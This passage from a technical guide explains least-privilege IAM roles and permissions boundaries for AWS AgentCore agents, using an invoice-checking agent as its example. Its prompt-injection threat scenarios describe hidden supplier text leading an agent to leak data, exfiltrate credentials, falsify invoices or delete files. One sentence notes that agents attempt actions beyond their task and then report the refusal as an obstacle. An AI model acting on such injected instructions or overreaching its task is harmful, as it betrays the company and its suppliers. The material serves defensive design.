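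AWS's rule also doesn't cover people who can influence an agent without invoking it. Suppliers have no permissions in the company's account, but the agent reads what they write. David C cites a stricter principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this principle, the agent would have no access to other suppliers' files while reading a supplier's invoice. A single fixed role can't change its privileges this way, so the company would have to split the work between roles or give each task narrower credentials.

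### Confused deputies and stolen credentials

Someone can misuse an agent's permissions in two ways, and different controls work against each. They can induce the agent to misuse its own authority, which makes it a confused deputy, or they can obtain the agent's credentials and use its authority directly.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the first with a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the output, and the compiler overwrote it.

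The user never gained the compiler's permissions. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would have left the directory's other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

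Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The company would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have supplied one for the output file. A user without access to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

The invoice agent also acts for more than one party. It gets its task from the accounting application and its permissions from the company, and it reads text from suppliers. If a hidden instruction in one supplier's text makes the agent put other suppliers' bank details in a report, that supplier has misused the agent's authority without seeing its credentials. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because developers can't remove this weakness from a model the way they can repair an ordinary confused deputy.

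If the same instruction makes the agent send its credentials to the supplier, he can make requests from his own computer, even after the microVM has shut down, until the credentials expire or the company blocks them. A condition on the source network could stop those requests, but not the confused agent's, because they come from the expected network.

The payment agent's program might compare each transfer with a list of approved suppliers, which would catch a false report from the invoice agent. But someone with the payment agent's credentials could skip that program and call the payment service directly. The role's permissions apply whether the request comes from the program or from someone using the credentials directly.

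### What the role's permissions don't govern

IAM controls whether the code can fetch an invoice from S3, but not what the code does with it afterwards. The code could alter the figures before checking them, or send the invoice anywhere the network allows. Removing the role's permission to read invoices would block further requests, but the microVM would still hold the files it had already fetched and everything in the prompt.

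The role's permissions also don't limit requests that need no credentials. For example, code can read files from S3 buckets that allow anonymous reads.

Credentials for services outside AWS have their own permissions. The invoice agent might need a key for an online exchange-rate service. An IAM policy can control whether the role may fetch that key from storage in AWS, but once the key is in the microVM, code there can use it for anything the service permits. The company therefore has to set the key's limits with the service that issued it.

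## What least privilege means for an agent's role

Within AWS, the company sets the code's limits when it writes the execution role's policy. The usual rule for such a policy is least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the rule its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They expected this to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also noted that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

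The permissions an agent needs to complete its job are harder to determine, because the model chooses its method while the program is running. To look for duplicate charges, the invoice agent's model might write code that compares an invoice with earlier invoices or with the agent's earlier reports. Either method could work, but they need different permissions. The company has to choose one method, write the policy for it and accept that AWS will refuse requests that only the other method needs.

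The company also has to decide how large "the job" is. The role must cover every invoice the agent will ever check, so even its narrowest policy is too broad for a single session, which needs only the few invoices it has to check that night. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends setting broad limits on the role and tighter ones on the credentials for each operation.

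### Permissions needed, used and granted

People discussing least privilege often confuse three sets of permissions: those the task needs, those the role has used, and those its policies grant. Given any two of these sets, either can include permissions the other lacks.

| Difference | Example | What the administrator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Granted but not needed | The role can list the bucket, although the accounting application supplies the file names | Remove the permission |
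| Needed but not granted | The role can't write under "reports" | Add the permission |
| Granted but not used | The role can call the model, but no invoices arrived this week | Find out why before removing it |
| Attempted but not granted | Code requested a payroll file and AWS refused | Investigate before granting anything |
| Used but not needed | Code fetched an old invoice that had nothing to do with its task | Find the cause, and narrow the role if possible |
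| Needed but not yet used | The agent has to check charges against a price list every quarter, and the first check is next month | Keep the permission |

An administrator can check the policies to see which permissions the agent has and the logs to see which it has used, but only someone who understands the agent's task can say which permissions the task needs.

### The invoice agent's policy

To do its task, the invoice agent needs permission to read invoices, write reports, call one model and write logs. The full policy also lets AgentCore fetch the agent's container image from Amazon Elastic Container Registry (ECR), AWS's storage service for such images.

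```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadInvoices",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/incoming/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "s3:ResourceAccount": "${aws:PrincipalAccount}"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "WriteReports",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
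      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/reports/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "s3:ResourceAccount": "${aws:PrincipalAccount}"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "CallModel",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1::foundation-model/example-model"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "WriteLogs",
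      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "logs:CreateLogGroup",
        "logs:DescribeLogStreams",
        "logs:CreateLogStream",
        "logs:PutLogEvents"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:us-east-1:111122223333:log-group:/aws/bedrock-agentcore/runtimes/invoice_agent-*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "FetchImage",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "ecr:BatchGetImage",
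        "ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ecr:us-east-1:111122223333:repository/invoice-agent"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "LogInToRegistry",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ecr:GetAuthorizationToken",
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The "Sid" is only a label. The reasons for each statement are as follows:

- **ReadInvoices** covers the "incoming" prefix because the agent can't know in advance what suppliers will call their files. It doesn't include permission to list the bucket. The policy examples in AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* do include it, because they are for a different job, customizing a model with a company's training data.
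- **WriteReports** lets the agent create reports but not read them back or delete them. It does let code replace an existing report, because S3 treats writing to an existing file name as an ordinary write. The company can turn on versioning, which makes S3 keep the earlier copies.
- **CallModel** names one model and allows only the action that returns a complete answer. An agent that displayed answers word by word would need a second action.
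- **WriteLogs** covers only this agent's logs. AgentCore puts a hyphen after the agent's name and doesn't allow hyphens in the name itself, so the pattern wouldn't match the logs of an agent called `invoice_agent_test`.
- **FetchImage** covers only the repository that holds this agent's image.
- **LogInToRegistry** lets AgentCore obtain a token for logging in to ECR. AWS offers this action only for the whole account, so the resource has to be an asterisk. The token gives access only to images that the role may fetch anyway.

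The policy is sufficient if S3 encrypts the bucket with its default keys. If the company used its own encryption key, the role would also need permission to use that key.

### The permissions that the platform needs

The last three statements are there mainly for AgentCore. The model's code doesn't need to download an image, but it can read the role's credentials, so it gets the platform's permissions too.

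These permissions are fairly safe if the policy names the agent's own resources. Code could add false entries to the agent's logs and mislead an investigator, but it couldn't delete entries or change the separate record in CloudTrail. It could also download the agent's image, but most of its files are already in the microVM, so the main risk is from older images in the same repository. Those may contain something the developers have since removed, such as a password.

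The company could avoid the image permissions by deploying its agent as a zip archive, which AgentCore also accepts. AWS's sample role for zip archives has no ECR permissions.

AWS's sample role for container images is much broader than the invoice agent's. Its log permissions cover every agent in the account, so code in one agent could write false entries in another's logs. Its image permissions cover every repository in the account and region. Its token permissions let the agent request tokens that identify the user it is acting for. One of them lets the agent supply any user identifier, which AWS doesn't verify, and AWS advises customers to deny that permission in production if their application can supply verified tokens instead. The invoice agent doesn't act for individual users, so its policy omits all the token permissions.

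AWS doesn't mark which permissions in the sample are optional, so the company should test its shorter policy before relying on it. For example, the sample includes permission to attach a resource-based policy to the agent's logs, but the otherwise similar role in AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, a guide to an older deployment tool, lacks it.

### What one wildcard can change

An asterisk in a policy is sometimes justified. "ReadInvoices" needs one, and the asterisk does little harm there because the rest of the name limits what it can match.

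Suppose the company wants the agent to save charts under a new "charts" prefix. An administrator changes the resource in "WriteReports" from `example-invoices/reports/*` to `example-invoices/*`. The agent can now save charts, but its role can also write under "incoming". A hidden instruction in one supplier's invoice could lead the model to write code that replaces other suppliers' invoices with versions that have different amounts or bank details. Before the change, such code could falsify the agent's reports but not the invoices, so an employee could have found the false reports by comparing the two.

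A wildcard in the action expands what code can do to the files. If the administrator changed `s3:GetObject` to `s3:*` in "ReadInvoices", code could delete invoices as well as read them. The permission would also grow without anyone editing the policy, because the asterisk would match any new file actions AWS later added to S3.

The administrator could have allowed the charts safely by adding the "charts" prefix to "WriteReports" as a second resource, which would not have covered "incoming". Naming each action in full, as "ReadInvoices" originally did, keeps deletion and any future actions out of the policy.

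### The starter toolkit's default role

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks that also studied the Code Interpreter's network gap, examined a role that nobody had narrowed. AWS's AgentCore starter toolkit set up an agent from the command line, along with a memory store, an image repository and an execution role. The policy that the toolkit wrote for this role had wildcards covering the whole account in four places:

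| What the default permissions covered | What someone controlling one agent could do |
|---|---|
| Every memory store | Read or change what other agents had saved from their conversations |
| Every Code Interpreter | Run code under the roles of other interpreters |
| Every image repository | Download the images of other agents and unrelated software, including source code |
| Every agent on AgentCore Runtime | Start other agents, including ones with more permissions |

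The permissions were more dangerous together than separately. An agent could read a memory store only if it had the store's identifier, which offered some protection because the identifiers are hard to guess. But Unit 42 found that an agent's image could contain the identifier of that agent's memory store, and the default role could download every image in the account.

Unit 42 reported this to AWS on 17 November 2025. In its clarifications on 28 January 2026, AWS said that the roles don't follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the default permissions are for development and testing.

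Palo Alto Networks sells products that look for agents with excessive permissions, so it benefits from findings like this one, but AWS accepted the central point in its reply. The study shows what the default role allowed, and Unit 42 demonstrated some of this with its own agents. It doesn't show how many customers used the role in production or whether anyone attacked them. It also assumes the agent is already compromised, though a successful prompt injection may be enough to compromise an agent that runs model-written code.

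The toolkit gave each agent its own role, named after the agent. This did little to separate the agents because each role's permissions covered all of them.

### Whether the defaults have changed

AWS has narrowed its documented defaults in some respects. By June 2026, the policy in AWS's guide to the toolkit had no permissions for memory stores, Code Interpreters or other agents. It still covered every image repository in the account and region, although the guide's advice for production limits this to the agent's own repository. A new default doesn't change existing roles, so a customer who used the toolkit earlier should check the role itself.

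AWS recommends a newer command-line tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. It deploys agents through the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK), a set of code libraries for setting up cloud resources. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Construct Library*, the CDK's guide to its AgentCore components, describes a narrower default that grants image access only for the repository the agent uses. But AWS still warns customers not to use the CLI's generated policies in production, and AWS's sample role covers every repository.

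Outside AgentCore, AWS has introduced a much broader default. In August, AWS (2026) announced role manager, a feature that automatically creates roles when a customer sets up certain services in AWS's web console. For a well-defined task, such as making backups, it grants only the permissions the task needs. But AWS can't predict what a customer's own code will do, so when someone creates a Lambda function, role manager attaches a policy called `PowerUserAccess`. AWS describes this policy as granting access to AWS services but not to the management of IAM, organizations or account settings.

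This default could be dangerous for an agent that runs model-written code in a Lambda function, where the code can read the role's credentials. A hidden instruction could lead the agent to read or delete data in almost any service in the account. AWS tells customers to turn off role manager and narrow its roles before using them in production.

Role manager is off by default in most accounts, according to AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager*. It is on by default in accounts opened through AWS's new sign-up process, where customers can't turn it off until they activate advanced features. An organization can block it in all its accounts with a service control policy, an organization-wide cap on permissions.

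According to AgentCore's documentation, role manager may also supply an agent's role. The service list in AWS's *Overview of role templates* shows the power-user template for Lambda but has no entry for AgentCore. A customer who accepts an automatic role for an agent should therefore read the role's permissions. Every role that role manager creates includes a record of its template.

### Deriving a policy from activity logs

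AWS suggests narrowing such roles with IAM Access Analyzer, a tool for reviewing permissions. Its policy generation works as follows:

1. The customer turns on CloudTrail and lets the role do its work for a while.
2. Access Analyzer reads the log of requests that the role made during a chosen period.
3. It drafts a policy that allows the actions it found.
4. An administrator fills in or narrows the resources, reviews the draft and replaces the old policy with it.

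Access Analyzer can also report permissions that a role hasn't used. AWS recommends reviewing these every quarter so that permissions from finished projects don't accumulate.

Logs can reveal needed permissions that a code review misses. AWS's *Deployment roles* describes how developers wrote a policy for the role that sets up AWS's sample system for running coding agents. They first listed the necessary actions by reviewing the code, then found 36 more in CloudTrail. The policy took seven rounds of deployment to reach its current form. Deployment software does much the same thing each time it runs, but a review of an agent's code would probably miss more, because part of that code doesn't exist yet.

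The draft covers only the activity that the log records. CloudTrail doesn't record reads and writes of individual S3 files unless the customer turns this on, and those requests make up most of the invoice agent's work. A draft based on the default log could therefore omit the agent's two most important permissions.

#### Rare but necessary actions

Suppose the company assigns its quarterly price check to the invoice agent and then generates a policy from one month's log. If no check ran that month, the draft policy omits access to the price lists, and the next check fails. A log covering a longer period would help, but some tasks occur only once a year or after an error.

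The developers of the sample system dealt with this by testing the whole life of a deployment: they created the system, updated it, ran tasks on it and deleted it. The company could likewise run the quarterly check in a test account before it generates the policy, though someone would still have to know that this rare task exists.

#### Logs that contain misuse

Access Analyzer drafts a policy from the log of what the role did, and the log doesn't record why. If a hidden instruction led the agent to read payroll files while its role had broad permissions, the draft policy would allow the role to keep reading them.

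A company can reduce this risk by collecting the log in a test account, using invoices written by its own staff. It should also compare the draft with a description of the task and require a reason for every action the description doesn't explain. Even without an attacker, the model may have written code that makes unnecessary requests, such as listing a bucket before opening a file whose name it already had.

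#### Starting broad or starting narrow

AWS gives conflicting advice about which permissions to start with. In its guidance for agents, it tells customers to start with none and add what each task requires. In its guidance for role manager, it tells them to start with broad permissions and trim them once they know what the code does.

Starting with a broad role is a poor choice for an agent with real data, because the role is broadest when the company knows least about how the agent behaves. Unnecessary access also causes no errors that would draw attention to it, whereas a permission missing from a narrow role produces a refusal that the developers can see. A broad role does get an application working sooner, and the risk may be acceptable for a few weeks when people have written and reviewed the code.

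A role that starts narrow can still become too broad if people respond to every refusal by granting more permissions. According to AWS, a common mistake with agents is to expand the role after an access error without asking whether the request was legitimate, and then never remove the added permission. Agents make this mistake easier because they may try things the task doesn't need and then report the refusal as an obstacle. Starting with a broad role is safe only if the account contains nothing that matters.

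### A coding agent whose next task is unknown

A general-purpose coding agent's past activity is a poor predictor of the permissions it will need. It might fix a web page today and change a database tomorrow, and a policy based on the first task would block the second. A policy that granted everything it might ever need would be close to `PowerUserAccess`.

Teams can avoid giving an agent many of the permissions it would otherwise need by separating writing code from deploying it. Editing files and running most tests happen inside the microVM and need no AWS permissions. In AWS's sample system, the role that deploys the system can create networks, databases and other roles, while the agent runs under a separate role with access to a database, stored secrets, logs, models and its own memory.

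If a task calls for new cloud resources, the agent can write the configuration, and a deployment system can apply it after a person reviews it. Without the review, the agent could use the deployment system's permissions indirectly through the configuration it writes.

Some developers will want the agent to work directly with cloud resources, for instance to find out why a service is failing. They could give it a separate AWS account with test data, where a broad role puts less at risk. The account shouldn't have access to production through other roles. Code running there could still run up large bills.

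Exact policies are also long. AWS limits each policy of the type used in the sample to 6,144 characters, so the sample's developers had to split the deployment permissions into three policies. Even after seven rounds, those permissions include every AgentCore action on every resource. The developers kept this wildcard because AWS's deployment service uses internal action names that differ from the public ones, and they could not make deployment reliable without it.

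### An agent whose job includes deletion

A least-privilege role must still allow deletion if the agent's task requires it. Suppose the company adds a retention agent that reads old invoices, decides which ones the company is no longer legally required to keep, and deletes them. Its role needs permission to delete invoices, and AWS can't check whether the agent has chosen the right ones.

The policy can still limit the damage from a wrong choice. For example, a program that doesn't use a language model could first move every invoice older than ten years to an "expired" prefix. The retention agent would then have permission to delete only under that prefix, so neither a mistake nor a hidden instruction could make it delete this year's invoices.

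Versioning can also make deletion reversible. In a bucket with versioning on, an ordinary delete hides a file but keeps its earlier versions. Removing a version permanently takes a separate permission, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, which the agent doesn't need. S3 can erase old versions automatically after a waiting period, such as thirty days, and the company can recover a file until then. The role should not allow changes to the versioning settings or the waiting period.

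Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing when a workflow includes both finding problems and fixing them, and additional approval for actions such as deletion. For the retention agent, this would mean one role that reads invoices and proposes deletions, and another that carries out the deletions an employee has approved. Code that read an old invoice with a hidden instruction would then have no permission to delete anything. The two roles' credentials would have to be in separate sandboxes, or the same code could read both.

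If the company deletes invoices based only on their age, it doesn't need an agent, because S3 can delete files automatically when they reach a certain age.

### One role per agent

A role shared by several agents needs every permission that any of them needs, so each agent also gets the permissions meant for the others. If the invoice agent and the payment agent shared a role, code in the invoice agent's microVM could approve transfers directly.

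Separate roles also make problems easier to investigate and stop. CloudTrail records which role made each request, so giving each agent its own role lets an investigator tell which agent was responsible. An administrator can revoke that role's sessions without interrupting other agents. Access Analyzer also produces a better draft policy, because the role's logged activity covers only one job.

Microsoft argues that each agent should have its own identity, a documented purpose and a named person responsible for it. In its example of how permissions grow without such a person, a team gives an agent broad read access because its first task only involves reading. The team later adds write access so the agent can fix the problems it finds, but doesn't reconsider the original role. Microsoft also warns that access to email, files, tickets and code may look harmless in each system alone but allow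 much more in combination. Giving each agent its own role makes such combinations easier to notice, because a reviewer can see all of the agent's AWS permissions in one place.

Separate roles add administrative work. AWS's sample coding system has sixteen or seventeen roles for its components, not counting roles for deployment or for an optional extra service. Each role needs a trust policy, a permissions policy and regular reviews. A company with fifty agents could end up with hundreds of roles, and reviewers with too many to check may approve them without reading them.

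The company could reduce the work with a template that defines the logging and image permissions once and fills in each agent's name automatically. Staff would then write only the statements that concern the task, and reviewers could concentrate on those. A mistake in the template would affect every agent, as the starter toolkit's wildcards did, so the template needs the most careful review.

Some agents can reasonably share a role. If the company ran three copies of the invoice agent on a busy night, separate roles with identical permissions would add work without limiting any of them further. For some services, Role manager similarly reuses an existing role if its permissions fit. But two agents that need the same actions may still need different data. For example, if one agent checks invoices for the company's German branch and another for its French branch, both could use the same list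 of actions, with a different prefix for each.

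## What a permissions boundary is and how it is evaluated

Someone may later widen the invoice agent's policy, as the administrator did by accident when adding the "charts" prefix. A permissions boundary limits the effect of such a change. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* defines a boundary as a policy that sets the maximum permissions that identity-based policies can grant to a user or role. A role with a boundary can take only the actions that both its own policies and the boundary allow.

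### A limit that grants nothing

A boundary contains the same kinds of statements as an ordinary permissions policy but differs in how an administrator attaches it. Boundaries are managed policies, which AWS stores separately so that several identities can use them. An administrator could attach the same managed policy to one role as a permissions policy and to another as a boundary. The first role would gain every permission in the policy. The second would lose any permission that its other policies grant but the boundary doesn't allow, and would gain none from the boundary itself.

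AWS illustrates this with a user called Shirley. Her boundary allows every action in S3, EC2 and CloudWatch (AWS's monitoring service), but her only permissions policy lets her create IAM users. Shirley can't do anything, because her boundary doesn't allow her to create users and her permissions policy doesn't grant her any S3, EC2 or CloudWatch actions. An administrator who wants her to use S3 has to add a permissions policy for it.

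A role can have up to ten managed policies but only one boundary, according to AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries*. AWS recommends that a central team write the boundaries, while developers create the roles for their own applications and write those roles' policies. The central team can let developers create a role only if they attach a particular boundary, and can deny them permission to edit or remove that boundary.

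AWS advises against putting boundaries on the developers themselves, because they do so many different things that a boundary covering all their work might exceed AWS's policy length limit. At the invoice company, the security team would therefore write the boundary, and the developers would attach it to the agent's execution role.

A permissions boundary is a policy that AWS checks when it receives a request. It doesn't isolate one program or system from another, as a security boundary such as a microVM does, so it doesn't stop code in the microVM from reading the role's credentials.

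### The rule without resource-based policies

Suppose first that no resource-based policy grants anything, and that the role and the resource belong to the same account. AWS allows a request if it passes three tests:

1. At least one of the role's identity-based policies allows it.
2. Every other kind of limit that applies also allows it. These can be a permissions boundary, a session policy (which narrows a single role session) and the organization's own policies.
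3. No applicable policy explicitly denies it.

The same rule can be written with sets of requests:

```
E = (I ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) − D
```

- **E** is the role's effective permissions.
- **I** is everything that at least one identity-based policy allows.
- **B** is everything that the permissions boundary allows.
- **S** is everything that the session policy allows.
- **O** is everything that the organization's policies allow.
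- **D** is everything that any of these policies explicitly denies.

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets", and the minus sign removes the denied requests. If a role has no boundary, B drops out of the formula, and S and O can drop out in the same way. I never drops out, because a role without any Allow statement has no permissions to limit. In Shirley's case, I contains only creating users, which B doesn't contain, so E is empty.

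Attaching a boundary can therefore reduce a role's effective permissions but never increase them. Widening an existing boundary can increase them if the role's policies already allow the added actions. Suppose several agents share a boundary, and the security team adds DynamoDB to it because one agent needs that database service. If another agent's policy already contains an overly broad `dynamodb:*`, which covers every DynamoDB action, that agent gains access too, although nobody has changed its policy.

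AWS first looks for an explicit deny in all the policies. It then checks them in this order: the organization's policies, any resource-based policy, the identity-based policies, the boundary and the session policy. The order can affect the result only when a resource-based policy is involved.

### A boundary for the invoice agent

The security team could write one boundary for every agent that works on invoices:

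```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadInvoiceBucket",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "WriteResults",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/reports/*",
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/charts/*"
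      ]
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ModelLogsAndImage",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "bedrock:InvokeModel",
        "logs:CreateLogGroup",
        "logs:DescribeLogStreams",
        "logs:CreateLogStream",
        "logs:PutLogEvents",
        "ecr:BatchGetImage",
        "ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer",
        "ecr:GetAuthorizationToken"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
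      "Sid": "NeverPayroll",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-payroll",
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-payroll/*"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The boundary is broader than the agent's policy in some places. It allows any model and any log because it has to suit several agents, and each agent's policy names the model and log that agent uses. The boundary also has to include the permissions that AgentCore needs. If it left out the three ECR actions, AgentCore couldn't fetch the agent's image, even though the role's policy allows it.

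The boundary allows no IAM actions, so code with the role's credentials couldn't remove the boundary even if someone mistakenly gave the role full access to IAM.

The table below shows the results of evaluating six requests when the administrator has made the "charts" mistake, so the role's policy lets the agent write anywhere in the invoice bucket. No session policy, organization policy or resource-based policy affects the results.

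| Request | Role's policy | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice under "incoming" | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Save a chart under "charts" | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Replace an invoice under "incoming" | Allows | Doesn't allow | Denied |
| Read an earlier report under "reports" | Doesn't allow | Allows | Denied |
| Delete an invoice | Doesn't allow | Doesn't allow | Denied |
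| Read a payroll file | Doesn't allow | Explicitly denies | Denied |

Only the policy allows the third request, which would let a hidden instruction falsify other suppliers' invoices. The boundary blocks it even if nobody has noticed the mistake in the policy. Only the boundary allows the fourth request, so the agent still can't read old reports.

The fifth request fails because of an implicit deny, and the sixth because of an explicit deny. Adding payroll access to both the policy and the boundary would therefore not allow the sixth request until someone also removed the Deny statement.

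The boundary does nothing about misuse that both documents allow, such as reading invoices that have nothing to do with the agent's current task.

### When the resource's own policy grants access

A permissions boundary limits what identity-based policies can grant. AWS states that the boundary doesn't set the maximum for resource-based policies, so a bucket's own policy can sometimes give an agent access that its boundary leaves out, depending on how the bucket policy identifies the agent.

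Suppose the purchasing team keeps price lists in a bucket called `example-prices`, in the same account as the invoice agent. Neither the agent's policy nor its boundary mentions this bucket. The purchasing team wants the agent to read the lists, so it adds this statement to the bucket policy:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/invoice-agent"
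  },
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-prices/*"
}
```

The "Principal" element specifies who receives the permission, in this case the execution role. A grant to the role makes up for the missing permission in the role's own policy, but the boundary must also allow the request. The request still fails because the boundary doesn't allow it.

The purchasing team could instead name one role session, with a principal such as `arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/invoice-agent/nightly-run`. The request would then succeed, because AWS gives the permission directly to the session and doesn't require the boundary to allow it. The bucket policy could identify the agent in four ways:

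| Who receives the grant | Must the role's policy allow it? | Must the boundary allow it? | Can the agent read the price lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole account | Yes | Yes | No |
| The role | No | Yes | No |
| The role session | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone, with a condition that the caller's role is `invoice-agent` | No | No | Yes |

#### Why the session is different

Dahan (2022), in *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation*, recounts a conference talk in which two AWS employees explained this behavior. Strictly speaking, requests come from role sessions and never from the role itself. AWS evaluates the request through a chain of identities:

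1. The account comes first.
2. The identity-based policy must allow the request before AWS reaches the role.
3. The boundary must allow it before AWS reaches an internal identity that the speakers called the boundary principal.
4. The session policy, if there is one, must allow it before AWS reaches the session.

When a resource-based policy grants access to the account, AWS still requires an Allow from the role's identity-based policy and from any permissions boundary and session policy. A grant to the role removes the need for an Allow from the identity-based policy, and a grant to the session removes the need for an Allow from any of the three. A grant to everyone has the same effect as a grant to the session because it also matches the session.

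The formula for a single account then becomes:

```
E = (O ∩ (((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ T)) − D
```

The symbol ∪ means "in either set". R is everything that resource-based policies grant to the role, and T is everything they grant to the session or to everyone. D now also includes explicit denies in resource-based policies. B and S do not limit T, but the organization's policies and explicit denies still do.

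Access to encryption keys and roles is stricter than this formula, because the key's policy or the role's trust policy must itself allow the request. Dahan notes that even a role with full administrator access can't use a key whose policy doesn't allow it.

#### Explicit denies still apply

AWS checks every applicable policy for Deny statements, even policies that don't need to allow the request. If the payroll bucket's policy granted access to the invoice agent's session, the agent still couldn't read payroll files, because its boundary explicitly denies all access to that bucket.

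AWS has a similar example with an IAM user called Nikhil. His boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs and doesn't mention Secrets Manager, the AWS service for storing passwords and keys. A bucket policy that lets Nikhil write to the log bucket has no effect, but he can read a secret if the secret's own policy lets him. Within the same account, a grant to an IAM user works even if the boundary doesn't mention the permission, just as a grant to a role session does.

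The security team should therefore add an explicit deny for any data an agent must never reach, as it did for payroll, because leaving the data out of the boundary is not enough. A Deny statement can also cover every bucket except those on a list, so the team doesn't have to name each sensitive bucket.

#### How likely the exception is

Granting access to a session by name is awkward because AWS doesn't accept a wildcard for part of a principal's name. The purchasing team would have to know the full session name in advance, and AgentCore sets that name when it opens the role session. AWS recommends specifying the role rather than the session wherever possible.

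The fourth kind of grant is easier to write by accident, and administrators may have a good reason to try it. If someone deletes a role and creates another with the same name, a policy that lists the role as its principal stops working, because AWS has stored the old role's internal identifier. A policy that sets the principal to "everyone" and adds a condition on the role's name keeps working, but it also gives the role a way around its permissions boundary. With the wrong condition operator, it can even make the bucket public, because some operators treat a missing role name as a match and anonymous callers don't have one.

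Dahan describes a safer version that names the account as the principal and puts the role in the condition. This version also keeps working when someone recreates the role, and both the role's policy and its boundary must still allow the request.

Boundaries can also cause the opposite problem, in which AWS refuses a request that the administrator meant to allow. A Deny statement in a resource-based policy can use the `NotPrincipal` element to exempt certain identities. AWS warns that such a statement always denies users and roles that have a boundary, even if it lists them as exempt. According to Dahan, this happens because the statement also applies to the internal boundary principal, which administrators can't name and so can't exempt. AWS recommends denying everyone and making the exception with a condition on the role's name.

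### When the resource is in another account

If the purchasing team moved the price lists to its own AWS account, AWS would evaluate each request twice. In the agent's account, it would check the role's policy and everything that limits it, including the boundary. In the purchasing team's account, it would check the bucket policy and everything that limits it. Both evaluations must allow the request, according to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*.

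Dahan explains that a cross-account request must pass every check in both accounts, whichever principal the bucket policy names, so the exception for role sessions doesn't apply here. The invoice agent could read the price lists only after the security team added them to its boundary and someone added them to its policy.

The resource's owner also keeps control of what others can do with it. In AWS's example, a developer's role has a policy that allows every action on the files in another account's bucket. The bucket policy lets the role read and write files but doesn't mention deletion, so the developer can't delete them.

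A company that can't check every bucket policy could therefore keep its sensitive data in a separate account from its agents. An agent's boundary would then limit every request for that data made under its role, however the bucket policy was written. But the company would have to manage more accounts and maintain permissions in both the agents' account and the data account.

### Boundaries and other limits in AWS

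AWS has three other kinds of policy that limit permissions in a similar way. None of them can grant anything.

| Policy | Who usually sets it | What it limits | Can it grant? | Does leaving an action out block a grant to a role session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions boundary | A central team in the company | Each user or role it is attached to | No | No |
| Session policy | Whoever opens the role session | That session | No | No |
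| Service control policy (SCP) | The team that manages the organization | Users and roles in the organization's member accounts | No | Yes |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | The team that manages the organization | Resources in the organization's member accounts | No | It can block only by explicit deny |

A permissions boundary applies to every session of a role until an administrator changes it, whereas the caller chooses the session policy for each session. When both are present, a request that depends on the role's own policy needs an Allow from that policy, the boundary and the session policy.

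An SCP is broader than a permissions boundary, and AWS's *IAM policy types* recommends it for rules that should hold across many accounts, such as a ban on leaving the organization. A boundary on the invoice agent's role is a simpler way to keep the agent away from payroll files, because it affects only the agent. An SCP would also block the payroll application unless the security team wrote an exception.

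AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* notes that SCPs don't directly affect resource-based policies. If the invoice bucket's policy let an outside company's users read files, an SCP in the invoice company's organization wouldn't restrict those users. The agent's boundary wouldn't either, because it limits only the agent's role.

RCPs fill this gap because they apply to a resource no matter who requests access, so the company could use one to refuse all access to its buckets from outside the organization. AWS suggests using RCPs to control who can reach the organization's resources, together with SCPs to control what its identities can reach.

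RCPs work differently from the other limits because AWS automatically attaches one that allows everything, and customers can't remove it. Any other RCP can therefore restrict access only through Deny statements. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists the services that RCPs cover, which include S3, Secrets Manager and ECR but not Bedrock. RCPs have no effect on resources in the organization's management account or on service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf.

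### Google Cloud and Azure

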